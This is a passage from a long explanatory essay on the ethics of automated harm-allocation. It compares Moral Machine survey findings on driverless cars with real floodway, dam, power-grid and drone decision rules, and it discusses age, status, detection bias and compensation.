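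The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's own answers, so visitors who moved one to the middle could be contradicting themselves. Paulo and colleagues plausibly suggest that this made people reluctant to change their stated preference about age. The same pressure makes the result for status more convincing, since visitors moved away from their earlier choices despite it.

### Did people still want to save more lives?

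Bigman and Gray also asked whether the number of people at risk should count. In the first study, when equal treatment was an option, 60.0% wanted the car to save the larger group and 39.7% chose equal treatment. In the second study the split was 81.6% to 17.9%, but researchers disagree about which answer got the majority. Paulo and Kirchmair's book gives 81.6% as the share who wanted to save more lives. Hölzer says that the supplementary table gives 81.6% for equal treatment, and that this undermines a central part of their case.

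Hölzer is almost certainly wrong. The main article doesn't print either figure, but Bigman and Gray write in it that lawfulness was the only substantial departure from their first study. They could hardly have written that if support for saving more lives had fallen from 60.0% to 17.9%. The Moral Machine team also compared the two supplementary tables for their published reply. They report that on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second study. A drop from 39.7% to 17.9%, about 22 points, fits that range. If Hölzer were right, support for equal treatment would have risen by about 42 points, which they don't mention.

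Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair also read the table as showing 81.6% for saving more lives. Their agreement adds little support, because two of them wrote the book that Hölzer is criticising, but the argument from the article and the reply doesn't depend on them.

Most respondents wanted cars to ignore sex and status but still to consider the number of people at risk. These preferences are consistent, since giving every person equal weight can be a reason to save three people rather than one.

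### What "equal" tells a car to do

If a car has to hit either a man or a woman, an instruction to ignore their sex doesn't determine which way it should steer. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people who ask for equal treatment really want impartiality, meaning that certain facts don't influence the decision. Impartiality only rules out some reasons for choosing, so the car also needs a rule for making the choice, such as staying on course, picking at random, or alternating between men and women.

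In one study, 102 participants faced three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. The impartial option always followed one of three rules, such as staying on course, and stated plainly who would die. Across the three rules, 89.5% of answers were impartial about sex and 73.5% about status, but only 41.2% were impartial about age, with the other 58.8% favouring the child. Staying on course was the most popular rule, ahead of choosing at random.

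In this small sample, large majorities favored impartiality about sex under every wording, but support for ignoring age fell from 77.3% to 61.1% to 41.2% as the answers became more explicit about what the car would do. People can therefore cite surveys both for the claim that the public wants cars to spare children and for the claim that it wants them to disregard age.

### Language models and the Moral Machine

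Researchers have also put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 configurations, counting different versions of a model and different reasoning settings separately. Standard models judged 10,000 generated scenarios each, and models that write out extended reasoning before answering judged 5,000 each.

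Takemoto calculated the same nine gaps for every model and measured how far they were from the human ones:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between the model's gap and the human gap, over all nine features)

Larger models tended to be closer to the human answers. A model ten times the size of another was on average about 21% closer, though size accounted for only half of the variation between models. Models that used extended reasoning also tended to be closer, especially small ones. For proprietary models, Takemoto had to use published estimates of their size.

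He calls this distance a measure of alignment with human preferences and says it doesn't refer to any universal moral standard. It would be a poor moral standard, as two hypothetical models show. The first matches the human averages except that it gives no weight to age, status, fitness or sex. Using the published gaps, its distance is √(0.49² + 0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12²), or about 0.63. The second matches every human average, including the preference for sparing executives over homeless people, except that it gives no weight to whether the car kills a person or a dog. Its distance is only 0.58, so it would score as better aligned than the first.

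One problem with the target is that it includes preferences that the Moral Machine's own visitors rejected when they set the sliders, so a model could move closer to it by acquiring a prejudice. The target is also a worldwide average, dominated by Western respondents, that may not match the views of any actual country. The study's finding that bigger models reproduce these answers more faithfully is interesting as a fact about the models, but whether a car should act on the answers depends on moral arguments, which surveys don't provide.

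### Counting the years people would lose

The simplest argument for counting age starts from what makes death bad:

1. Death harms a person mainly by taking away the life they would otherwise have had.
2. Someone who would have lived another 60 years therefore usually loses more than someone who would have lived another ten.
3. When harm is unavoidable, a machine should cause as little of it as possible.

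The controller should therefore minimise the expected years of life lost, not the expected number of deaths. Health economists reason similarly when they compare treatments by the years of life each adds.

Suppose the pedestrians at the crossing are a couple in their mid-seventies who can each expect to live another 12 years, the cyclist is a woman in her early forties who can expect another 40, and the occupant is a child of about twelve who can expect another 70. The expected loss from braking is then 2 × 0.30 × 12 + 0.01 × 70 = 7.9 years of life.

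| Manoeuvre | Expected deaths | Expected years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.61 | 7.9 |
| Swerve left | 0.52 | 21.4 |
| Swerve right into the barrier | 0.40 | 28.0 |

Counting lost years instead of deaths reverses the whole ranking. A car that minimises deaths hits the barrier, while one that minimises lost years brakes and puts each of the elderly pedestrians at a 30% risk of death. The second car would still brake with five elderly pedestrians on the crossing, although that would mean 1.51 expected deaths. With six, it would swerve at the cyclist.

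It is hard to deny altogether that people who die young lose more than people who die old. Most of us think a child's death is sadder than a death at 90, and the reason surely has something to do with the years of life lost. The difference would also matter to people who refuse to add up different people's losses, since one person's loss of 70 years is still bigger than another's loss of 12.

A rule that minimises the years of life lost takes account of more than age. Women tend to live longer than men and rich people longer than poor people, so a controller that estimated remaining years accurately would favour a woman over a man of the same age, and a banker over a cleaner. It would also give less protection to anyone with a disability or illness that shortens life. Engineers could prevent this by using age alone and assuming the same lifespan for everyone. That seems wise, but the car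 would no longer minimise the years people actually stand to lose, which was the rule's aim. A defender of the rule would then have to explain why fairness overrides accuracy about sex, wealth and disability but not about age.

### A fair share of life

The fair innings argument avoids some of these problems. It holds that everyone is entitled to a reasonable span of life, say 70 years, and that people who haven't yet had it should take priority over people who have. On this view, the child comes first because she has lived so few years, whatever her prospects.

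The two arguments lead to different conclusions about a 30-year-old with two years to live. Counting years gives him almost no protection, while the fair innings argument protects him almost as much as anyone his age. Unlike counting years, the fair innings argument gives no reason to choose between people of 75 and 85, because both have had their share. At the crossing, both arguments favour braking, because the two pedestrians have passed 70 and nobody else has.

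A defender can add that age is unlike sex or race, because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. A rule that favors the young over the old may treat people unequally on any given day but equally over their lives. Someone planning for her whole life might even choose such a rule, since she has to survive her youth to reach old age.

This is probably the best argument for counting age, but it works much less well for people who are already old when the rule comes in. A woman who is 75 when the software is updated has never benefited from the rule, and it will count against her from then on. Her complaint resembles that of Taurek's southerners, who pay for a ship that always goes north. Eventually nobody would have this complaint, but that would take most of a lifetime.

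The 70-year threshold is also arbitrary. Applied strictly, it would have the absurd result of giving a pedestrian one day short of 70 priority over any number of people a week older. Priority that declines gradually with age is more reasonable, but somebody must choose how fast it declines, and that choice determines whether the car brakes at the crossing.

### Equal standing

The opposing view is that people have the same right not to be killed, however long they have left to live. The law doesn't treat the murder of an 85-year-old as a lesser crime than the murder of a 20-year-old. John Harris, the philosopher who imagined the survival lottery, argued in the 1980s that everyone who wants to go on living has the same thing at stake, the rest of their life, and that nobody knows how long that will be.

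Harris's point about uncertainty is weak, since a controller works with probabilities and a child will very probably outlive a pensioner. The comparison with murder is better, but it shows only that age can't justify killing somebody who could have been left alone. At the crossing, the car endangers someone whatever it does, and the question is what may decide between people who all have the same right not to be killed.

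Precedents from medicine are less helpful than they seem. Hölzer, Paulo and Kirchmair point out that people took personal characteristics into account in deciding whom to rescue or treat in the French Revolutionary Wars, on the Titanic and during the Covid-19 pandemic. Those were decisions about who would get scarce help. On Foot's account of duties, a doctor who gives the last ventilator to a younger patient fails to aid the older one, whereas a braking car that steers towards two elderly people because of their age injures them. A person may therefore accept age as a reason for distributing aid but reject it as a reason for choosing whom to injure.

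People over 70 would also know about the rule in advance. If one walk in ten million ended in a case like the crossing, and every car braked instead of hitting the barrier, an older pedestrian's risk of death would go up by about three in 100 million per walk. That increase is negligible, but she might still object because every car that passed her would be programmed to give her death less weight than other people's. A cyclist at the blocked crossing is in danger because of where he happens to be riding, and next week he may be the pedestrian, but the older pedestrian can't expect to change places with the people the rule favours.

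According to Paulo and colleagues, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found in 2021 that this sort of programming outrages people even when the car kills members of a group they don't favour. Outrage doesn't prove that a rule is wrong, but it suggests that the older pedestrian's complaint isn't just self-interested.

The objection applies with more force to sex and status, because the argument about whole lives doesn't apply to them. Few people live half their lives as one sex and half as the other. The usual argument for counting status is usefulness, since saving a doctor might also save her patients. But a controller can't know whether a doctor is about to perform surgery or has retired, and a society that protected people according to their usefulness would give the least protection to those who already have the least. According to Hölzer, Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's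 designers, has explained that the designers included status to highlight the limits of using such experiments to inform policy.

Bigman and Gray make a similar point about race, which the Moral Machine left out. They argue that if the game had forced visitors to choose between black and white people, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude from this that the public wanted racist cars.

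Weighting deaths by remaining years therefore looks hard to defend. At the crossing it raises expected deaths by half, and it makes sex, wealth and disability count unless engineers deliberately make the estimates of remaining years inaccurate. Age is most defensible as a tiebreaker. If a car must hit either a child or an adult, and the risks and numbers are the same, sparing the child causes no additional deaths, and the fair innings argument gives some reason to do it. Germany's ethics commission rejected even this in 2017, saying that any distinction based on personal features such as age should be prohibited.

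### Worth and fragility

A controller can also use age to estimate how badly someone will be hurt. Older people's bones break more easily, and they are more likely to die from the same impact, so using age this way tends to protect them.

Suppose the 0.30 in the crossing example is the risk for an average adult, and the true figure for each of the two pedestrians, who are in their mid-seventies, is 0.45. Expected deaths are then 0.91 for braking and 0.40 for hitting the barrier, which strengthens the case for a car that minimises deaths to hit the barrier and protect the pedestrians. A car that minimises lost years still brakes and puts them at risk, because braking loses 11.5 expected years and hitting the barrier loses 28.0.

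Engineers can test how their software uses age by running a simulation in which they change people's ages but keep each person's probability of death fixed. If the car's choice changes, the software is using age to judge how much a death matters. If the choice changes only when the probabilities are allowed to vary with age, the software is using age to predict the risk of death.

A severity scale can favor some people over others by age or status even if the software has no entry for either. For example, if an engineer used court awards for lost earnings to set how severe each injury is, the software would treat an injury to a young lawyer as worse than the same injury to a retired cleaner.

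A car that minimises expected deaths can harm people because they are likely to survive. If it must hit either a frail man or a healthy young woman, it hits the woman, just as it would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. At least this reason doesn't rank her below anybody. She would have a stronger complaint if the car had guessed her chances from her sex and age group, and she happened to have brittle bones.

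Ignoring age altogether can also make estimates of harm less accurate. The Munich planner's harm formula has no input for age, so it gives a frail 80-year-old the same chance of serious injury as an athlete hit at the same speed, and tends to underestimate the danger to the 80-year-old. Engineers could correct this error if the rules banned using age only as a measure of worth, but not if they banned using it for any purpose.

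### What a car can detect

Most of this discussion assumes that the car can identify the people in front of it. According to Hölzer, present systems can't reliably detect age, sex or social status, and can't always count people, particularly when one is standing behind another. Height may suggest that someone is a child, but it doesn't distinguish a child from a short adult. No camera or lidar could measure a person's remaining years of life. In practice, a rule that gave priority to children would give priority to people the software classified as children.

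Cars can treat groups unequally without any such rule, simply because they detect some people better than others. Hölzer describes three ways in which this happens:

- Sensors pick up small bodies less easily, which puts children at a disadvantage.
- The images used to train the software may include too few people from some groups.
- Engineers may optimise the software for average performance and never check the results separately by, say, body size or skin tone.

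The disability-rights organisation DREDF gives an example of the second and third of these problems in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*. It warns that designers decide what counts as normal human appearance and movement, and may treat disabled people as "edge cases" who matter less during development.

Detecting children later than adults can cause serious harm on an ordinary street. Suppose a car travels at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 21 metres to stop. If it detects an adult at 21 metres, it stops just in time. If it doesn't detect a child until 18 metres, it hits her at about 23 km/h. This can happen without anyone writing a rule about children, and the car faced no dilemma, because braking earlier would have harmed no one.

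Poor detection also changes what a car does in a dilemma. Suppose the controller at the crossing multiplies each pedestrian's risk by its confidence that the shape ahead is a person. With full confidence, the car hits the barrier. If its confidence for both pedestrians is below 65%, braking scores less than 0.40 and the car brakes. This has the same effect as counting their risk 35% less because they were at fault, although they have done nothing wrong. If the car fails to detect one of the pedestrians, it calculates 0.31 expected deaths for braking, so it brakes and puts both of them at risk.

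Using the software's confidence in this way is reasonable if that confidence is accurate, because some shapes really are shadows or signs. It becomes unfair when the software is systematically less confident about some people than it should be. If the software is 60% confident that each shape in a group is a person, but 95% of them are, the car exposes those people to danger that it would have directed elsewhere if they had looked more typical.

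The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* points out that the lidar and radar on Waymo's cars don't register race, which is a good reason to expect less racial disparity than in a car that relies on cameras alone. Other disparities can still arise because the software must classify what the sensors detect and predict how it will move, and it learned to do so from examples. Someone in a wheelchair may show up perfectly on lidar and still move in a way the software doesn't predict.

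The article adds that human drivers also find children harder to see than adults, so the car should be compared with the driver it replaces. That comparison is right for deciding whether to allow driverless cars near a school. But a manufacturer that could narrow the gap in detection between children and adults at reasonable cost should still do so, because a car may be safer than a human driver for both and still leave children with an unnecessarily large share of the remaining danger.

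To check whether the software detects children or wheelchair users as reliably as other people, engineers need test images labelled with those categories, which is information that equal treatment is supposed to exclude. They may also have to add more examples of the groups the software misses. A ban on collecting personal characteristics at any stage would hide unequal detection. Engineers can instead use the labels in training and testing but keep age, sex and status out of the objective that compares one person's death with another's. They can also make the car slow down wherever detection is uncertain, which protects the people it detects least reliably without identifying them.

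## Floodgates, power grids and falling aircraft

The people who run a dam or a power grid often know decades ahead whom their rules will harm, while a car's software may not know whether it is facing a child or an adult. Engineers wrote some of these rules long before anyone programmed a car, and several have since been used in real emergencies.

### The levee at Birds Point

The Ohio River joins the Mississippi at Cairo, a small city in Illinois. The Missouri side has a floodway, about 130,000 acres of mostly farmland between a levee on the riverbank and a second levee several miles behind it. In a very large flood, the US Army Corps of Engineers can let the river through the riverbank levee. This lowers the water at Cairo by an estimated seven feet, according to *Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway* (2011).

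The original 1928 plan required no decision during a flood. Engineers would lower eleven miles of the front levee by 3.5 feet, so that the river would spill over and break it once the gauge at Cairo reached 55 feet. Such a stretch, called a fuseplug, is a controller with one threshold and no software. But the Corps couldn't lower the levee until the government had bought enough rights to flood the land, and the government still hadn't done so when a record flood arrived in 1937. A handful of residents took up arms to stop the opening, the governor sent the National Guard, and engineers used dynamite to open the levee.

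Under the plan of 1986, people act at set river levels:

- at 56 feet, a tow leaves its yard with the equipment
- at 59 feet, crews begin preparing the levee for explosives, and they finish by 60 feet
- before 61 feet, if forecasts show a further rise, the president of the Mississippi River Commission orders the breach

In 2011 that president was Major General Michael Walsh. Camillo (2012), the commission's historian, describes Walsh's decision from inside the command post in *Divine Providence*. On the afternoon of 1 May the gauge stood at 59.9 feet, and the crews hadn't started loading explosives. Walsh told them to start, but lightning delayed them until five the next morning. The river had passed 61 feet by about 10:30 a.m. and stood at 61.7 feet by ten that night. The crews breached the levee at 10:03 p.m., and the river near Cairo fell by nearly half a foot in the first hour, according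 to USGS's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach*. Three days later it was almost four feet below the peak forecasters had expected without the breach. The floodway's farmers lost crops worth an estimated $85 million.

Walsh had days to decide, whereas a car has perhaps two seconds. In that time, the National Guard searched the floodway for anyone still there, and Missouri took its objections to the US Supreme Court, which refused to stop the operation. A commission member who owned land in the floodway withdrew from the decision.

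The extra time also allowed Walsh to hesitate. Truthdig's *How the Army Corps' Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City*, an investigation by ProPublica and Reveal, reports that he passed up chances to act sooner, against his advisers' advice, and once delayed a step because it would "create a stir with the public, the press and politicians". It also reports allegations that Cairo's demographics and lack of political clout contributed to the delay. A Corps spokeswoman replied that the deliberations were about preparing the floodway, not about whether Walsh would use it. That fits poorly with Camillo's account, in which Walsh still wasn't certain on 1 May that he would give the order. Walsh told Discover, in *Getting Personal*, that the decision was clear once the forecast reached 63 feet. These accounts don't establish why he waited, but a trigger that a person can postpone is open to pressure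 in a way that a fuseplug isn't, and the delay left people behind weakening levees in danger for longer.

### The Wivenhoe manual

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, stores drinking water and also holds back floods. Its engineers open the gates according to a manual with ranked rules. Australian Water Association's *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (2021) lists the objectives in force during the flood of January 2011, from the most important down:

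1. Keep the dams structurally safe.
2. Give urban areas the best possible protection from flooding.
3. Minimise disruption to rural life in the valleys.
4. Finish the flood with the reservoir full.
5. Minimise harm to plants and animals along the river.

Structural safety comes first because the dam is mostly rockfill, which water can wash away if it flows over the top. Jerrard (2012), in *Examination of Wivenhoe Dam*, quotes the manual's warning that a failure would be catastrophic. Protecting the dam can therefore require engineers to flood part of Brisbane to avoid a much worse flood there. Most of the people harmed would have been in danger anyway, unlike the cyclist at the crossing.

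The second and third objectives put the interests of two groups in conflict. Even moderate releases submerge low bridges and cut off rural communities. Holding water back keeps the bridges open but uses up space in the reservoir, so the engineers may have to release more later, when it will reach homes in the city. Meeting the lower-ranked objective early in a flood, while the city still looks safe, can therefore make the higher-ranked one harder to meet afterwards.

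The manual turned the objectives into four strategies, W1 to W4, for increasingly serious floods. W4 applied when engineers predicted a lake level above 74 metres, and it allowed unlimited releases to protect the dam itself. A computer model forecast lake levels and river flows, and a flowchart guided the choice of strategy, but people made the choice and ordered the gates to open. *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, by the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, notes that the flowchart conflicted with the manual's own description of W2. A programmer would have to resolve this contradiction before the software could run, whereas engineers can work around it and argue about it later.

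On 11 January 2011 the engineers moved to W4 and released water that added to the flooding in Brisbane. Flood victims sued. In 2019 a court in New South Wales found the operator Seqwater and others negligent, essentially for releasing water too late. Seqwater won its appeal in 2021 by arguing that its senior flood engineer had followed a legitimate strategy. By then, the state of Queensland and another water company, SunWater, had agreed to settle for A$440 million.

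The appeal was about whether the engineers had acted negligently, so it doesn't show that their strategy flooded the fewest homes or that the ranking was right. The first revision after the flood, in September 2011, made no substantive change to the objectives, according to the revision history in Seqwater's *Wivenhoe Dam and Somerset Dam Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2021).

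### Relays that cut off whole districts

People make fewer of the decisions on power grids, because grids can fail within seconds. In Great Britain the current alternates 50 times a second when supply matches demand, and more slowly when demand is higher. If the frequency falls too far, power stations disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the whole country. Network companies therefore install relays that disconnect a district, without anyone having to confirm it, when the frequency drops below a set value.

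On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line, and a gas power station and an offshore wind farm both lost output. National Grid ESO (2020), which ran Britain's electricity system, puts their combined loss at 1,378 megawatts. It was holding 1,000 megawatts of backup, enough to cover the loss of the largest single generator. Smaller generators also disconnected, and *GB Power System* (2019), by the government's energy emergencies committee (E3C), estimates the total loss at about 2,100 megawatts. When the frequency fell to 48.8 cycles a second, the first group of relays cut off about 973 megawatts of demand. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* reports that 1.1 million customers were disconnected within 80 seconds of the lightning strike.

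National Grid ESO explains that the regional network companies had chosen the relays' settings in advance. The cuts were shared among the networks of England and Wales, but within each network some districts lost power while their neighbours kept it. Customers got their power back within 90 minutes, though transport problems lasted for much of the day, according to E3C's *Great Britain power system disruption review*. Some trains stopped because their own protective equipment shut them down when the frequency fell, even though no relay had cut their power.

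The case for having the relays is very strong. UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* suggests that they arguably saved the system from complete collapse by disconnecting some customers. Those customers would have lost power in a collapse too, probably for much longer, so they can only complain about why the companies picked their district.

That complaint is stronger if cutting them off achieved little. About 600 megawatts of small local generation also disconnected at this stage, possibly because it was on the same circuits. If so, the cuts reduced the shortage by less than 400 megawatts. On a sunny afternoon, a district with many solar panels can supply nearly as much power as it uses, so disconnecting it then inconveniences everyone there and barely reduces the shortage. Companies could avoid some of these cuts by having relays detect which way power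 is flowing before they disconnect a district.

### Who kept their power in Texas

In February 2021 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, also had to cut off customers, but this time people gave the orders. During a severe cold spell, ERCOT was short an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation for more than two days, nearly half its record winter demand, according to FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). It started ordering outages early on 15 February, and at the worst point had cut off 20,000 megawatts. American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* reports that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. The state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most from hypothermia, though not all were due to the outages.

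ERCOT decided how much demand to cut and gave each local utility a share. The utilities then chose which circuits to disconnect. They tried to spare circuits that served hospitals and other critical sites, and they kept others in reserve for automatic relays like the British ones. A household on the same circuit as a hospital could therefore stay warm while one a street away had no heating. Patients who relied on medical equipment at home could register with their utility, but registration didn't guarantee them power.

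Many gas facilities were also unprotected. According to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, ERCOT hadn't anticipated that its outages would cut power to gas production and processing. Losing that gas can leave power stations short of fuel, which makes the electricity shortage worse. A controller that counted only the people on each circuit would make the same mistake, because very few people live at gas facilities.

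Exemptions also lengthen the outages for everybody else. Suppose a utility has 100 equal circuits, of which 40 serve critical sites and 30 are reserved for relays, leaving 30 that it can rotate. If ERCOT orders it to cut ten circuits, each of those 30 can be off for eight hours a day. If ERCOT orders it to cut 30, all of them stay off until the shortage ends. Something like this happened in Texas, where outages that ERCOT had announced as rotating lasted for days in some neighbourhoods.

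### How least economic loss favours richer districts

A grid operator could instead program a controller to minimise economic loss. Economists estimate the cost of each megawatt-hour not supplied from lost output and from what customers would pay to avoid an outage. In an invented example, the controller must cut power for four hours to one of two districts, each of which uses 100 megawatts.

| | Business district | Residential district |
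|---|---|---|
| Residents | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Loss per megawatt-hour | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Economic loss from the outage | $4.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Each resident's risk of dying | 1 in a million | 5 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The controller cuts off the residential district, which saves $3.6 million and adds 0.36 expected deaths. Its objective doesn't include wealth, but it counts a loss of $120 for each resident of the richer business district and $15 for each resident of the poorer residential one, so it gives one person in the first the same weight as eight in the second. Factories and offices account for part of this difference. The rest may reflect only what people can afford, since a family that would pay $20 to keep the heating on isn't necessarily less cold than one that would pay $200.

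Adding a price for each expected death can reverse the choice. The two totals are equal at $10 million per death, and at any higher price the controller cuts off the business district. The US Department of Transportation has recently used a value of over $13 million, the same for everyone. But if the programmer based the price on earnings, say $14 million in the business district and $4 million in the residential one, the totals would be $5.36 million and $2.8 million, and the controller would again cut off the poorer district.

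A defender of the objective could say that economic losses hurt people too, including poor people who work in the business district, and that the $3.6 million could pay for a lot of insulation. Those are good reasons to count economic loss, but the money helps the people left in the cold only if somebody spends it on them. An operator could limit expected deaths first and use economic loss to choose among the remaining options.

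The same weighting affects floods when engineers add up damage to property. Destroying 100 houses worth $600,000 each does $60 million of damage, while destroying 300 houses worth $150,000 each does $45 million. A floodgate controller that minimised this total would flood the 300 cheaper houses. If the Corps had compared only the value of property in Cairo, a poor city of fewer than 3,000 people, with the value of the farms across the river, it might have protected the farms instead. The breach also relieved pressure on levees protecting other towns, so the real comparison included much more than Cairo and the farms.

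### Fixed and rotating outages

Rotation seems fairer than leaving the same districts without power, but whether it saves lives depends on how outages cause harm. Suppose a shortage lasts 24 hours and three of twelve equal districts must be off at any time. The operator can cut off three districts for the whole day or each of the twelve for six hours. Both plans total 72 district-hours without power.

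In a cold spell, doubling the length of an outage probably more than doubles the danger, because houses take time to cool. If each person's risk grew with the square of the hours without heating, rotation would cause a quarter as many deaths as cutting off three districts for 24 hours (12 × 6² = 432, against 3 × 24² = 1,728). But if most deaths occurred soon after the power failed, when traffic lights went out and medical equipment stopped, rotation would cause four times as many, because it would expose twelve districts to that period instead of three. Shorter turns can reduce some of these dangers. A home ventilator with a three-hour battery fails in a six-hour outage but could survive several two-hour ones if the battery has time to recharge in between.

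Automatic relays can't rotate an outage in the seconds they have, but the network companies could reassign districts between emergencies so that the same people don't always lose power first. If they divided the country into 20 groups and moved a different one to the front each year, every group would be first in line to lose power for one year in 20. This wouldn't slow the relays, though engineers would have to check that each group used enough electricity for its disconnection to stop a fall in frequency.

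### Choosing where an aircraft comes down

An uncrewed aircraft with a failing engine has no occupant to protect, so everyone it endangers is on the ground. Its software, or a remote pilot if the radio link still works, can compare landing sites by expected deaths:

expected deaths = people per square metre × area the wreck strikes × probability that a person struck dies

Suppose a failing delivery drone can come down at once in a car park with 1,000 people per square kilometre, or try to reach a field with only 100. To reach the field, it must cross a shopping street with 4,000. The wreck would strike 20 square metres and kill half the people in that area. The car park has 0.001 people per square metre, so coming down there gives 0.001 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.01 expected deaths. The same calculation gives 0.001 for the field and 0.04 for the street. If the drone has a 10% chance of falling short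 onto the street, flying on gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0049 expected deaths, about half the figure for the car park. If the chance is above about 23%, the drone should come down in the car park. This chance is especially hard to estimate just after something has broken.

The number of people at each site is uncertain too. Census maps show where people live, so a school playground may appear empty at noon. NASA engineers have tried to address this with Safe2Ditch, a research system for small drones. It picks a site from a stored list, checks it with a camera on the way down, and can divert to another if someone is there.

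Operators make most of these choices before take-off, when they plan routes and emergency sites. European regulators grade the danger on the ground by the aircraft's size and speed and by how many people it will fly over, which encourages operators to keep away from crowded areas. But a single flight is as dangerous to a person in a village as to a person in a city, since the wreck would cover the same area. If an operator sends 50,000 flights a year over one village because few people live there, expected deaths go down, but each villager bears the risk of all 50,000.

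For each commercial rocket launch, US rules cap the expected number of casualties among the public at 1 in 10,000 and the risk to any individual member of the public at one in a million. A drone regulator could protect the village in a similar way, but the limit would have to cover a whole year of flights rather than each flight separately.

### Repeated burdens and payment in advance

Most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes drivers, so some might accept a rule before knowing which they will be when it applies. Farmers in the Birds Point floodway already know that their land would be flooded to protect Cairo, Illinois. They are like Taurek's islanders in the south, who know that the rescue ship will always go north. A plan that lowers the total damage gives the farmers no reason of their own to accept it.

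The US government paid them, and by 1942 it had bought the right to flood 106,858 acres at an average of $17 an acre. The Corps next used that right in 2011. At 4% interest, $17 would have grown to about $255 by then, while crop losses were about $650 per acre of the floodway. On these assumptions, the payment covered about 40% of the lost crops and none of the damage to homes. People who bought land there later had presumably paid less because of the risk, which gave them some compensation too. The government did not have to pay tenants and farmworkers, because they didn't own the land.

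After the Corps opened the floodway in 1937, its head, Major General Edward Markham, told Congress that no plan was satisfactory if it depended on "deliberately turning floodwaters upon the homes and property of people", even if the government had paid for the right to do so. His objection has some force because the government could compel owners to sell that right. A fair price reduces their loss but doesn't show that they agreed to it. The objection is a weaker argument against having a floodway at all, since the water would otherwise have gone somewhere else, perhaps onto the land of people who had been paid nothing.

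Some owners received nothing beforehand, because the government bought no rights over about 20,000 acres that it said the river would flood anyway. Owners sued after 2011, and Midpage's *Big Oak Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2017) summarises a ruling that required more evidence from both sides. The owners had to show how much extra flooding the operation had caused on each piece of land. The government could then try to show that the same flood-control system had done the land more good than harm. Counting benefits over many years is reasonable, because the levees had kept the farms dry in many lesser floods, but the people in Cairo were protected without having their own land flooded.

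In Houston, the government put off paying for some of the land it expected to flood. When the Army Corps of Engineers planned the Addicks and Barker dams in the 1940s, it considered buying all the upstream land that would flood in the largest storm it planned for. It bought only the lower part because the interest saved by not buying the rest exceeded the expected flood damage, according to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Ablan v. US* (2025). The Corps also recognised that it would eventually have to flood the remaining land to protect the city. In 2017, Hurricane Harvey brought a storm of almost exactly the size it had planned for, and the water spread into private homes.

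The Federal Circuit ruled in December 2025 that the government had taken a permanent right to flood these properties and owed the owners compensation. One flood was enough to count as a taking because the properties lay where the dams were designed to hold water. The trial court had awarded about $455,000 for six test properties, but the appeals court sent some of those sums back for reconsideration, so the amounts still weren't settled after more than eight years.

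The Corps had also flooded homes below the dams by releasing water during Harvey. Marzulla Law, which represented upstream owners, reports in *Court of Federal Claims Finds Takings Liability for Downstream Flooding* that the operating manual allowed the releases, and that a court has found the government liable for the downstream flooding too. It is reasonable for the government to pay on both sides. If it has to compensate whomever it floods, it has no financial reason to flood people who are less able to sue, and it has a reason to count all the damage when it designs the dam.

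Compensation still depends on what the law recognises as property. In 2019 the Corps kept a spillway open for a total of 123 days to protect New Orleans, and the water destroyed oyster beds. Mitchell Williams' *Fifth Amendment Taking* describes how the oyster farmers had to argue in court that they had a property interest protected by the Constitution.

Paying in advance works best when people can leave before the harm arrives, as they did at Birds Point. No payment compensates someone who dies, and a cyclist who happens to be beside a car has no chance to accept payment for the risk of being hit. Power outages are between these cases. Many factories already accept cheaper electricity in return for being cut off first, and their consent is real because they can refuse the offer. A similar discount for households would appeal most to people who need the money, some of whom might also be least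 able to keep warm without power. An operator offering one should probably exclude anyone whose life depends on electricity and limit how long each outage can last.

### Controllers that learn

People wrote the rules in all of these cases, but researchers have also trained controllers by trial and error to run simulated reservoirs and grids. RTE, the French transmission grid operator, has held competitions for such software, called Learning to Run a Power Network, since 2019. In the standard version of RTE's simulator, a run ends as soon as any customer loses power, so the software learns to avoid outages but gets no practice in choosing whom to disconnect.

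In everyday operation in 2025 and 2026, machine learning seems mostly to forecast rainfall, river flow, demand, and wind and solar output. People and conventional programs then use those forecasts. There doesn't appear to be a well-documented case of a learned controller deciding by itself which community to flood or which district to cut off. But a forecast can already affect who is harmed under a written rule. If a model predicted too little rain at a dam like Wivenhoe, engineers would hold back water for too long, which would keep the rural bridges open but put the city at greater risk. They would close bridges unnecessarily if it predicted too much.

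If engineers trained a floodgate controller to minimise insured losses because insurers keep good records, the controller would learn to send water towards people who couldn't afford insurance.

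## Whether such cases occur and matter

The engineers at Birds Point and the utilities in Texas left records of whom they flooded or cut off. Nobody seems to have published a comparable record for driverless cars. Several engineers and philosophers argue, for different reasons, that the debate about whom a car should hit is a distraction.

### Rare events and large fleets

The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) cites a US government study in which driver error was the critical reason for 94% of crashes. The article argues that policymakers should stay focused on preventable causes of death such as alcohol and texting, and that automation will make trolley-style cases even rarer.

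A large fleet can still expect to meet such cases. If they arise independently at a steady rate, then

probability of at least one case = 1 − e^(−rate × distance)

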